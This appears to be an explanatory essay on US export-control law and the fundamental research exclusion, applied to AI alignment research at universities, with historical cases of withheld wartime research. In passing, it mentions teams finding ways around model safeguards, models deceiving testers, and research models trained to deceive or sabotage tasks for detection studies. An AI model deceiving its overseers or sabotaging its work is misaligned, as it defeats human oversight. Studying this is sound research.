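# The fundamental research exclusion and the power to restrict university research in war and emergency

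## What the fundamental research exclusion is and where it came from

The fundamental research exclusion is a set of provisions that keeps the results of fundamental research outside US export controls. Fundamental research here means basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which the researchers have accepted no secrecy or proprietary restrictions. President Ronald Reagan signed a related policy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), in September 1985. Under that directive, the government restricts federally funded fundamental research by classifying it, and unclassified research stays open unless a statute provides otherwise. These rules are a large part of why a university group in the United States can post a paper on most subjects without asking the government first.

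Reagan's officials wrote the policy for the Cold War, and it has never been tested in a war between great powers. Such a war would be the hard case for open research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as intended and to check whether they do. If the United States were fighting a rival that also built advanced AI, could the government stop a university from publishing an alignment result or letting a foreign student work on it, and under which law? Much depends on who paid for the work and what the researchers signed. The exceptions in the 1985 policy matter as much as the rule, because any legal route to restriction either uses one of them or bypasses the policy.

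### Classification and export control

Classification is a formal government decision that information is secret. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information may then have it, and this applies to Americans as well as foreigners. The National Academies advise the US government on science. Their 1982 study, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, led to the 1985 policy and called classification the most stringent of the available controls. It also noted that most universities would not take classified work, and that some would do it only in off-campus facilities.

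Export control depends on who receives the information. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence articles, services and technical data. Sending a controlled item abroad may require a licence, and because "technology" includes know-how, a conversation can be an export.

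An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. If a professor in Illinois teaches a controlled manufacturing technique to a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats the lesson as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), lists access, training and collaboration among the ways such a transfer can happen. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and how the recipient will use it.

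Export control is the more awkward of the two systems for a university. Because laboratories have foreign students and journals have foreign readers, a licence requirement on a result would restrict seminar discussion and, in practice, publication. The exclusion prevents this by placing the results of fundamental research outside the EAR, so researchers may generally share them even with nationals of countries that the US government regards as a concern.

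The government also has milder ways to restrict research. In 1982 the National Academies listed three: conditions in research grants, visa restrictions, and voluntary agreements to hold papers back. For the last, they cited the agreement under which the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, reviewed manuscripts on cryptography and negotiated changes before publication.

### The Soviet dispute and the Corson report

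Lewis Branscomb (1985), IBM's chief scientist, dates Washington's argument over restraints on scientific communication to 1976 in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. That year the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, produced its Bucy report. The argument sharpened in January 1982, when Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that scientists' desire to publish and the government's need to protect some information were both "powerful forces", and that a fair balance would be hard to find. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, quotes the speech in *What price security*, written after he had chaired the National Academies study sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation.

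Corson's panel agreed with the security agencies that the Soviet Union had obtained a substantial amount of US technology, much of it directly relevant to military systems, and was giving intelligence assignments to some of the people it sent on scientific exchanges. But it disagreed with them about the universities' role, reporting a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had been the source of "very little" of the problem. It also doubted that the Soviets could gain significant direct military benefit from US science in the near term.

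This finding only compares campuses with other channels of leakage, and it describes the situation in 1982. The panel expected some university scientists to move from basic science into technologies with military relevance, which might make campuses a much more attractive target for theft. It was especially concerned about the know-how that visitors gain by working on a US project for a long time, and less about published papers.

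The panel was firmer about the drawbacks of controls. They could slow the scientific progress that the US lead depended on and limit the training of engineers. They also could not protect information for long against a determined adversary with many other channels, some of them beyond US jurisdiction. The panel saw more merit in "security by accomplishment" than in "security by secrecy".

Its recommendations followed from that. Most university research should be entirely free. Where government-supported work would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, the government should consider classifying it. Between the two lay a small "gray area" that might justify limits short of classification, and the National Academies set a strict test for it. No limit on access or communication should apply to any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these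 conditions:

- the field is moving fast, with a short path from basic science to application;
- the technology has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and the research concerns process or production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States is the only source of the information, or the other possible sources are friendly countries whose controls are as secure.

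A project that fails any one condition faces no limits. The panel's example of a gray area was large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research overlapped with manufacturing technology that had possible military uses. Alignment research would easily meet the condition about speed and might well meet the one about military use. The condition about sources is harder to meet, because a project fails it if scientists in a rival country already have the same knowledge.

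Even for work that met all four criteria, the panel would have allowed only two limits, both by written agreement. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from directly participating in a project it funded, though not from classrooms or buildings. It could also ask to see specified manuscripts when the author sent them to the publisher. It would then have 60 days to seek changes but could not order them. The panel also advised the government not to use the EAR and ITAR to deal with gray areas in government-funded university research. The White House did not adopt this last recommendation.

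### NSDD-189, clause by clause

The dispute continued after the Corson report. *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a 1986 article in the materials-science journal *MRS Bulletin*, sets out what each side thought was at stake. In 1985 the Defense Department had argued, citing the Soviets' own estimates, that data from some 35 targeted conferences had saved Soviet military research roughly 100 person-years of effort. That is good evidence that Soviet agencies planned their conference visits, but the damage it describes is small, about a year's work for a hundred engineers.

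Scientists complained that the government had begun to restrict unclassified papers. Presidents of twelve scientific and engineering societies wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to object to what they saw as a new category of classification, under which such papers could usually go only to US residents. They refused to sponsor closed sessions at their meetings. William Carey, the executive officer of the AAAS, told Congress in 1986 that government interference over several years had held back hundreds of prepared papers, and that universities had come under pressure to watch their foreign students.

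Reagan signed NSDD-189 on 21 September 1985. The White House (1985) announced it six days later and described it as an answer to the "widespread concern" that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries could restrain the open exchange of fundamental science. The policy itself is a single paragraph in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

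Fundamental research is "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition distinguishes it from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, where secrecy is normal. Research therefore qualifies if its results are ordinarily published, whether or not they are militarily useful, and applied work qualifies as readily as basic work.

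According to the *MRS Bulletin* article, Stephen Gould of the AAAS noted that scientists had not commonly used "fundamental research" as a descriptive term before a draft of the directive appeared in May 1984. Officials admitted that contract managers might disagree about whether a project was applied or fundamental. An Energy Department security official guessed that at least ten definitions were in circulation.

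The directive says that the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". This makes openness the default, but the directive does not say which official decides what is possible or what evidence that decision needs. In peacetime, agencies have mostly read the phrase as a strong presumption in favour of openness, but a wartime official could read it as permission to restrict research.

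The directive makes classification "the mechanism" for control where national security requires it. This clause did the most for universities, because it closed the gray area of research that was unclassified but still restricted. Corson's panel would have tolerated manuscript review and limits on foreign participation for a few unclassified projects. Under the directive, an agency that wants to control the results of federally funded fundamental research must formally classify them or leave them alone, unless a statute allows other controls. Branscomb welcomed the clarity because everyone understands the classification process, and many campuses would simply decline a classified project.

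The clause covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and early readers disagreed about how far the policy applied beyond universities. Branscomb thought that in principle it covered open, non-proprietary work in corporate and national laboratories. The *MRS Bulletin* article concluded that the directive did not formally settle the status of industrial contract work or of the government's own research. The directive is clearer about funding. Its stated purpose is to govern information from federally funded research, so an alignment project funded by philanthropy or a company gets little from it. The project's researchers must rely on the exclusion in the export rules, which define fundamental research without any funding condition.

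Agencies must decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant or contract. According to *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, this gives a university whose rules forbid secret research time to turn the project down. But the directive also tells agencies to review all existing awards periodically for potential classification, so an open project can become secret midway. By 1986 the Air Force had promised not to restrict a contract's results later if it had not warned the researchers when they signed, though the directive contains no such promise.

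The paragraph ends by forbidding any restriction on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The word "conduct" helps universities because it extends the protection beyond publication to the research itself, and therefore to who may take part. The trouble lies in the exception, which still allows restrictions provided for by statute.

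Critics noticed the exception within months. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it a loophole through which the administration was again seeking control. Its main evidence was the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive, which stressed that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information under statutes that Congress had passed for the purpose. The memorandum did not mention openness or caution in using that power. Branscomb, who admired the directive, also identified two ways an agency could still restrict research. One was classification. The other, "more subtle", was to use the law behind the ITAR or the Export Administration Act, which was then the statute behind the EAR.

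The criticism was right about the text, because "applicable U.S. Statutes" can include new laws, and the category has grown since 1985. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, has listed provisions that allow the government to restrict scientific and technical information. They come from patent law, the Atomic Energy Act, the arms-traffic rules and three laws on terrorism, bioterrorism and homeland security passed after the attacks of September 2001. The exception also reverses the Corson panel's advice. The panel had wanted the government to keep export controls out of the gray areas of government-funded campus research, but the directive left those controls available and ruled out the panel's milder remedies.

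In practice, export law has mostly left open research alone because the officials who wrote the export rules borrowed their definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189. In May 1986 the Commerce Department proposed rules that defined the term in almost the same words as the directive and stated that university research would normally qualify. COGR and other academic groups attacked a provision in the draft under which a university could lose this protection if it accepted specific national security controls on a government-sponsored project. The current EAR definition, which Mayer Brown quotes, has a similar condition. It does not cover research on which the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The barrier between export law and open research is therefore a regulation that the Commerce Department wrote and can amend. NSDD-189 would not by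 itself prevent an amendment, because it makes an exception for statutes.

### Legal rank, and whether the policy is still in force

NSDD-189 is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, and its text offers no remedy to a researcher whose agency ignores it. It declares the policy of "this Administration", which was Reagan's, and a later president can rescind or replace it with a signature. In June 2026, for example, President Donald Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

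Because the directive is so easy to replace, universities have repeatedly asked governments to confirm it. The first big push came in 2001, after Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites, from Commerce to State Department control, which made them subject to the ITAR. COGR reported that academics whose work involved satellites were declining to speak at conferences abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues. It also complained that the ITAR defined fundamental research more narrowly, exempting the resulting data but not the hardware and processes used to produce them, so a foreign student might be free to read the paper but need a licence to work on the experiment. COGR wanted the government to reaffirm NSDD-189 and to state that the directive exempted such research from the ITAR.

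The government granted half of this. A council at the Center for Strategic and International Studies had separately raised similar concerns, and on 1 November 2001, seven weeks after the September attacks, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, replied to its co-chairman, the former defence secretary Harold Brown, on behalf of President George W. Bush. In her *Letter on NSDD-189* (2001), Rice wrote that the administration would review the export controls that affect basic research and that "in the interim" the policy in NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect". The letter therefore confirmed the policy only for a limited time, and it did not address how the directive and the ITAR fit together. The directive nevertheless outlasted the interim, and the Congressional Research Service (2004) still described it as current federal policy three years later.

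However, Jacques Gansler, a former under secretary of defense, and Alice Gast, a former vice president of MIT, wrote in 2008 that many research institutions had faced more limits on publishing and on participation since 2001. They were also concerned that officials were labelling more projects "sensitive but unclassified", the sort of halfway category that NSDD-189 had meant to rule out. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes them in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008), which reports the Pentagon's response. In a memorandum of 26 June 2008, John Young, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, told the armed services and defence agencies not to restrict the results of contracted fundamental research unless the research was classified, and not to manage such work in a way that led to limits on foreign researchers or on publication.

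Young's successor, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical memorandum on 24 May 2010. FAS (2010) found the reason for the repetition unclear. Carter did address the statutes loophole as far as an under secretary could, by telling programme managers not to structure, manage or execute unclassified fundamental research awards in ways that made them subject to export controls. This instruction is more useful to a researcher with Pentagon money than the directive's general language, because it requires the officials who draft the award to keep it clear of the exception.

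The two memoranda also widened the exception. Reagan's directive allows restrictions on unclassified work only where a statute provides for them. Young allowed them where a "statute, regulation, or Executive Order" required them, and Carter used much the same list. Under the Pentagon's wording, a president could therefore restrict unclassified research by executive order, without a vote in Congress. An under secretary cannot amend a presidential directive, so Reagan's wording ought to prevail. In a war, though, contract officers would probably follow their own department's memorandum.

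COGR (2025) reported that the Defense Department has since reaffirmed NSDD-189 in guidance cleared for release on 2 August 2025. The guidance directs officials to avoid publication reviews and export-control constraints on fundamental research unless a statute or regulation explicitly mandates them. It presumes that basic research (budget code 6.1) is fundamental wherever it takes place, and that the next, more applied category (6.2) is fundamental when the work happens on a campus. A researcher with a Pentagon grant can therefore check the code on the award to find the starting presumption.

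In March 2026 Mayer Brown called NSDD-189 "still-current" but warned universities that pressure on it was growing. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, kept the term "fundamental research" in the name of the security initiative it announced in January in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The new measures mostly concern who does the research and with whom. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, includes the principle that protecting sensitive science must also protect Americans' rights and liberties. It also calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. An agency can vet and monitor research this way without classifying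 a result or blocking a paper. NSDD-189 was therefore very probably still in force for federally funded work in December 2026, though it lasts only as long as the president chooses to keep it.

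## How to tell whether a research project is covered

Whether export controls apply to a project's results depends on the wording of three regulations, regardless of who pays for the project. Section 734.8 of the EAR deals with fundamental research, section 734.7 of the EAR deals with published information, and section 120.34 of the ITAR deals with both. The EAR matter more for alignment research because the ITAR apply only to work that concerns a defence article, meaning something on the State Department's list of military items.

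The regulations apply to individual pieces of information and software, so one project can produce a paper that anyone may read and a dataset that a foreign student may need a licence to open. Information outside the exclusion is "subject to the EAR", which means that the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending it to some countries or people, not that sharing it is banned. Technology that is not on the department's control list is classed as EAR99, and most exports in that class need no licence. Only a team without the exclusion has to check each transfer.

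### The test under the EAR

*“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, gives the current text of section 734.8. When the text took effect in 2016, the bureau answered common questions about it in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Together, the regulation and the answers give a five-question test.

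1. Is it research in science, engineering or mathematics? Alignment work passes easily, whether it is a proof about how an ideal agent would behave or an experiment on a chatbot. The text no longer asks whether the work is basic or applied.
2. Does the research community ordinarily publish and share results of this kind? The bureau presumes that it does for work at an accredited US university, though evidence can rebut the presumption. Research in a company laboratory can qualify as well.
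3. Does the team intend to publish these particular results? Under the regulation, researchers intend to publish only to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. A sincere wish to publish does not help a team whose contract forbids it.
4. Has the university or a researcher accepted a restriction on publication, or on who may take part, for proprietary or national security reasons? If so, the results it affects are generally outside the exclusion. A clause that merely mentions export law, or reminds the team that the government can classify information, does not count.
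5. If someone reviews the paper first, does the review look only for patentable ideas or for confidential information that the sponsor itself supplied? Both kinds of review are allowed, but a patent review may cause no more than a temporary delay. Scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research centre may also go through their employer's own release system.

Sponsor review clauses need the closest reading because two that look alike can have opposite effects. Research can still qualify if a company checks a draft only to make sure it does not reveal data the company provided. According to the bureau, the research no longer qualifies if the company may also consider whether to keep the new results as a trade secret, even if it would need the researchers' consent to do so. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* also treats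 an open-ended duty to hold a paper "pending review" as disqualifying. It counts any clause that lets the sponsor decide, by nationality, who can join the project as a restriction too.

Informal arrangements can destroy the exclusion, just as contracts can. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns investigators that limiting foreign nationals on a project to satisfy a sponsor can have this effect and expose both the investigator and the university to penalties. A principal investigator who agrees by email to keep Chinese students off a project may therefore have changed the project's legal status without telling the university's lawyers.

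Under the EAR, a team that passes may share its results with anyone, before or after publication. In the bureau's examples, a researcher may tell a visiting Chinese expert on advanced ceramics about unpublished results, or correspond about results with an Iranian expert, without a licence. The bureau adds that the researcher should probably assume the Chinese visitor will be debriefed afterwards about anything of military value. The officials who apply the exclusion evidently know that it lets some useful knowledge out.

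Other laws still apply. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to a country under US sanctions may require a licence.

### Results and inputs

The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not controlled technology or software released to the team for the work. If a chip company gives a university group its confidential manufacturing data, the group's paper may still be fundamental research. But showing the data to a Chinese student in the group is a deemed export, and the company must find out beforehand whether it needs a licence.

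The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2015 draft stated that inputs "such as information, equipment, or software" were not results unless they came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters objected that this arbitrarily narrowed NSDD-189's protection for the conduct of research. The final notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) shortened the sentence but kept the principle. The commenters had a point, since a student needs access to the inputs to do the research, but NSDD-189's exception for statutes allowed the bureau to keep the rule.

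An input to a project raises no licence question if the team is free to publish it. If a company shares proprietary information with a university and lets the researchers publish all of it, the bureau does not treat the sharing as subject to the EAR. The licence question arises only if the researchers promise to withhold the information. For any foreign student in a laboratory, it is therefore useful to check whether the results are fundamental research and whether everything the student sees along the way is also meant for publication.

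Physical objects never qualify for the exclusion. The bureau gives the example of a joint British and American university project on how the Marburg virus spreads. The two universities may discuss methods and findings freely, but sending virus samples to Britain requires a licence. In 2016 two commenters asked the bureau to exclude physical products of research too, and it refused.

The bureau does not treat giving a foreign person access to controlled equipment in the United States as a release of technology unless the person learns controlled technology from it. Technology for the "use" of an item normally has to cover all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, unless the control list names fewer for that item. A foreign doctoral student who runs experiments on a university's cluster of advanced AI chips will usually learn only how to operate it.

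### When researchers accept a restriction

According to the bureau's answers, if researchers accept a restriction on particular findings, only the information they hold back becomes subject to the EAR. The rest of the project stays within the exclusion. The change is not retroactive, so past conversations do not become violations, but sharing the information in future may need a licence.

A laboratory that restricts its own results, or an investigator who removes a passage because of security concerns, also loses the exclusion for the withheld material, even if nobody outside the team asked for secrecy. In alignment research, for example, teams sometimes find a way around a model's safeguards and describe it only in general terms. The published paper is covered, but the detailed method becomes subject to the EAR once the team decides to withhold it. The more cautious team therefore has more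 legal duties than one that publishes everything. Few such methods are likely to need a licence for most destinations, but the team has to check.

Results count as fundamental research again once the sponsor's veto expires, or once the sponsor clears the paper and leaves the researchers free to publish. They do not have to be in print yet, as long as the team intends to publish them.

Government restrictions work slightly differently under the EAR. The bureau describes a contract that gives the Defense Department ninety days to review papers before publication and requires its approval for any foreign national who joins the project. Researchers who obey those terms need not worry about the EAR, but sharing results in breach of them may bring export penalties, including criminal ones, on top of penalties for breaking the contract. Similarly, if a team volunteers for government review, its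 work counts as intended for publication when the team releases it consistently with that review.

One commenter in 2016 argued that the government could restrict research it funds only by classifying it, which is how many universities read NSDD-189. The bureau called this incorrect, citing its authority over unclassified technology. Its example was funded research that fails the conditions of section 734.8, so it was not claiming power over research that meets them. A grant clause that makes research fail one of those conditions can expose it to export control even if it is unclassified.

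### The ITAR version

The State Department's definition of fundamental research, in *22 CFR Part 120*, is narrower than the EAR definition. The work has to take place at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. Research at a nonprofit alignment laboratory that grants no degrees, or by a US professor at a foreign university, could meet the EAR definition but not this one.

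| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Place of research | Anywhere, including a company laboratory | An accredited institution of higher learning in the United States |
| What the exclusion frees | Technology and software | Information |
| Review for patents or a sponsor's own data | Allowed | No express allowance; accepting "other restrictions on publication" ends the protection |
| Federal funding with specific access controls | Still covered if the team obeys the controls and is free to publish | Not fundamental research |
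| Posting on the internet | Counts as publication | Not listed; general public release requires agency approval |
| Country of a deemed export | The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every country of present or past citizenship, and of present permanent residency |
| Help to foreign persons | Mostly uncontrolled unless it transfers controlled technology | May be a defence service |

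Universities noticed the difference between the EAR and the ITAR on sponsor review before the others. When Commerce and State both proposed new definitions in 2015, eleven commenters told Commerce that differing standards would make compliance difficult and asked both agencies to use the EAR standard, according to the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 rule. State postponed its revision, and the ITAR still have no list of permitted reviews. A cautious university would treat a sponsor's patent review as harmless under the EAR and ask its lawyers about it under the ITAR.

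The defence-service rule is easy to overlook because it controls help rather than information. A defence service includes assisting a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, with the design, testing, modification or use of a defence article. The State Department requires approval for such help even if all the information used is in the public domain. For example, a professor can publish a technique for making AI systems follow instructions, but may need a licence to help a foreign colleague apply it to the control software of a weapon on the munitions list.

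Part 125 of the ITAR, *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (eCFR), allows a US university to disclose unclassified technical data without a license to a foreign person who is its full-time regular employee. The employee must keep a permanent home in the United States while in the job and must not be a national of a country to which the State Department prohibits arms exports. The university must also warn the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons. A German postdoctoral researcher might qualify, but a Chinese one would not, and neither would a student with a part-time assistantship.

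A team that does not know whether its work involves a defence article can ask the State Department to decide whether an item is on the munitions list, through a procedure called a commodity jurisdiction request. The department aims to give a preliminary response within ten working days, and an applicant who has no final answer after 45 days can ask for faster treatment.

### Published information and preprints

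Unclassified technology or software is also outside the EAR once it is published, even if it did not come from fundamental research. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, it counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example through open libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, open conferences or public websites. A company's internal research therefore qualifies once the company puts it on a public website.

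Some commenters in 2016 thought this wording too generous. One said that releasing controlled but unclassified technology would free it from control, and another called internet posting a loophole because a site might be obscure. The bureau confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and told researchers that the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information". A person who breaks a contract by publishing, or who posts information that belongs to someone else, may still face penalties under other laws.

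A preprint (a paper posted before peer review) counts as published once it is on a public server, even if no journal has accepted it. Before posting, researchers may send the manuscript to a co-author in Beijing or an editor in London if they intend to make it public on acceptance. The rule on conferences is a little stricter. Organisers may choose attendees on technical merit and charge a reasonable fee, but they must allow notes. Researchers who present new results at a closed AI safety workshop that bans notes have not published them, and must rely on the fundamental research provision instead.

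The rule has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets separate conditions. Certain computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun also stay under the EAR. Commerce added the firearms exception in 2020 by amending the regulation, so it can remove a category of information from "published" that way.

Preprints are less clearly protected under the ITAR than under the EAR. The ITAR's list of ways into the public domain includes bookstores, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States, but not the internet. General public release "in any form" counts only after the responsible agency approves it. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that under the EAR, anyone not under a restriction can make information public, while under the ITAR they must use one of the listed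 routes or get the State Department's explicit authorisation. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* gives clients the same warning.

University fundamental research has its own entry on ITAR's public domain list, so a professor's preprint should be safe. There is some doubt about unpublished results, because the list opens by defining the public domain as information "which is published". The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* cautiously says that unpublished results may need a federal agency's approval for release. The entry probably does cover them, since it refers to research whose results are "ordinarily published" and would add little if it covered only papers already in print. But a university handling data on a defence article has reason to prefer the cautious view, because it faces the penalties if it is wrong.

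### Three peacetime examples

In each of these cases the team works at an accredited US university, one member is a Chinese citizen without permanent residency, and nothing in the project is a defence article.

The first example is an interpretability paper, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers by studying its internal activity. The team downloads the weights of an openly released model, which are the learned numbers that, with the model's code, make up a working model. A foundation pays for the work and asks for no review. The results are covered because the input is public, the team intends to publish everything, and nobody has accepted a restriction. The Chinese member may join every discussion and read every draft. The only thing left to check is whether the model is really public. A copyrighted file can still be "published", but a model that its developer sends only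 to approved applicants may not be public at all. If the developer also supplies unreleased training data in confidence, that input needs its own check.

The second case is a safety evaluation of an unreleased company model under a confidentiality agreement. If the team queries the model remotely and the agreement requires the company's approval for any paper, the results are not covered while that requirement lasts. A review that only removes the company's own confidential information would leave them covered, but this depends on how the agreement defines that information. If the definition includes everything the model writes during testing, the company can block the findings themselves, such as evidence that the model deceives its testers. Once the company clears the paper without conditions, the cleared findings are covered. Until then, the university has to check whether the team's Chinese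 member needs a licence to see them.

Access to the model is a separate issue. Commerce had long held, including in three published advisory opinions, that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive its technology or source code. On 12 June 2026, however, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a stated export. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could be given the company's Mythos and Fable models, and it treated remote access as a release, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). While the controls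 were in force, the exclusion would not have helped a university evaluator, because the model was an input to the research.

In the second case, then, the results are not covered under the current agreement. They would be covered if the agreement limited review to patents and material the company supplied, set a deadline for that review, and stated that the team owns its findings and may publish them. No wording can guarantee the team's access to the model if Commerce decides to require a license for it.

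In the third case, the team trains its own model and posts the paper, code and weights on public websites. All three are covered. The EAR exclusion has expressly included software since 2016, when 32 commenters objected to a draft that mentioned only technology. Some pointed out that researchers may write their findings in computer language. Once the files are public, section 734.7 protects them as well. Code that contains its own encryption needs to be checked against the separate conditions for encryption software.

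The weights used to raise a harder question because in January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A university model would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. The rule also did not cover openly released models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* notes, and its text referred to the definition of "published" in section 734.7, which the essay *The open weight paradox* quotes. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

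The answer changes if the team publishes the paper but withholds the weights. Alignment researchers sometimes train a model to deceive or to sabotage its tasks so that they can test ways of catching it, and they may judge the model too risky to release. The exclusion still covers the paper and the code, but the weights become subject to the EAR as soon as the team decides to restrict them. Sharing them only with vetted laboratories would not restore the protection, because the public could not get them. Now that the 2025 control is gone, sharing such weights will usually not require a licence, but the team should check each foreign recipient, including its own Chinese member, and record the result.

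## Government requests to hold research back

A paper that meets every requirement of the export rules can still go unpublished because an official asked its author to wait. NSDD-189 offers little protection against this. It forbids agencies to restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research without a statute, but a request that the author is free to refuse is arguably not a restriction. Such a request requires no declared emergency or new regulation, so it is probably the first thing the government would try in a great-power war.

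### How a request works

Requests to hold research back often come from someone the researcher already trusts. In 1940 physicists approached other physicists, and in 2011 an expert board approached flu researchers on behalf of the government that had funded them. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) dealt directly with AI companies.

The two sides then settle terms, sometimes very loosely. The terms may cover only a few details in one paper, or they may cover the research itself and who may work on it. The result also depends on who decides which work is too sensitive. An intelligence agency has more reason to object than a panel of scientists would, because it will get the blame if a dangerous paper appears and no credit if a useful one does.

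A request ends when the author publishes, when the government takes the work into a secret programme, or when people stop following the arrangement. Few of the requests described below came with a firm end date. A researcher who agrees to a request should ask for an end date and ask which passages are the problem, who will decide, and whether the official is relying on any statute.

Researchers have agreed to such requests for several reasons. Some share the government's fear of the enemy, and others want to avoid something worse, such as a new law. Many depend on the government for grants or licences and do not want to risk the consequences of refusing. That last pressure was obvious in 2026. Anthropic had shut off its Mythos and Fable models in June after the Commerce Department's "is informed" letter, and the encryption talks with the NSA began that summer. Cooperation was also becoming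 routine by then. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain new models before other trusted partners got them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes this arrangement as a "voluntary framework".

A request has no legal force, but agreeing to one can have legal consequences. A team that withholds findings indefinitely loses the exclusion for those findings, just as it would if it withheld them for its own reasons.

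### Fission papers, 1939 to 1946

Scientists began keeping atomic bomb research secret before the government did. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, said so in a talk that *Physics Today* printed in 1955, after his death. He said Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, was mostly responsible. Mark and Scher (2025) quote Fermi's remark in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of whether US law would allow the government to classify AI research.

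Szilard's first attempt to stop publication on chain reactions failed. In February 1939 he asked physicists in the United States and Europe to withhold their papers on the subject, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Researchers at Columbia University held theirs for a few weeks, but released them after Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published in *Nature*.

The second attempt, which lasted, began in 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a screening system to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The case for it grew stronger in June, when *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and the British protested. The council set up a committee under Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, and Breit ran the part that dealt with uranium. Journal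 editors sent him manuscripts that touched on fission, he consulted a few specialists, and if they saw a danger he asked the author to wait. The journal recorded when it had received each paper, so an author who agreed to wait could still show who had been first. In 1946 *Physical Review* printed a 1941 report on plutonium by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues with a note that they had voluntarily withheld it.

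Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project, published in 1945, praised the scientists for their complete cooperation. It also gave a reason the committee's job became so easy. War work soon absorbed most of the country's physicists, and most of those who could have written a dangerous paper were working for the government in secret. The number of papers that reached the committee fell almost to nothing.

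The best evidence that withholding made a difference concerns graphite. Fermi's group at Columbia measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite would work well in a reactor. Szilard pressed for the figure to stay out of print, and it did. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Arvin Quist, whose history of classification Mark and Scher quote, thought the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The historian Mark Walker has disputed this account, arguing that German officials knew purer graphite could work and rejected it because of the cost. Either way, the Columbia figure was unusually well suited to secrecy, because it was a single number that kept those who had it from wrongly ruling out graphite.

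Withholding papers also alerted a Soviet physicist to the bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American and British journals. He concluded from their absence that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

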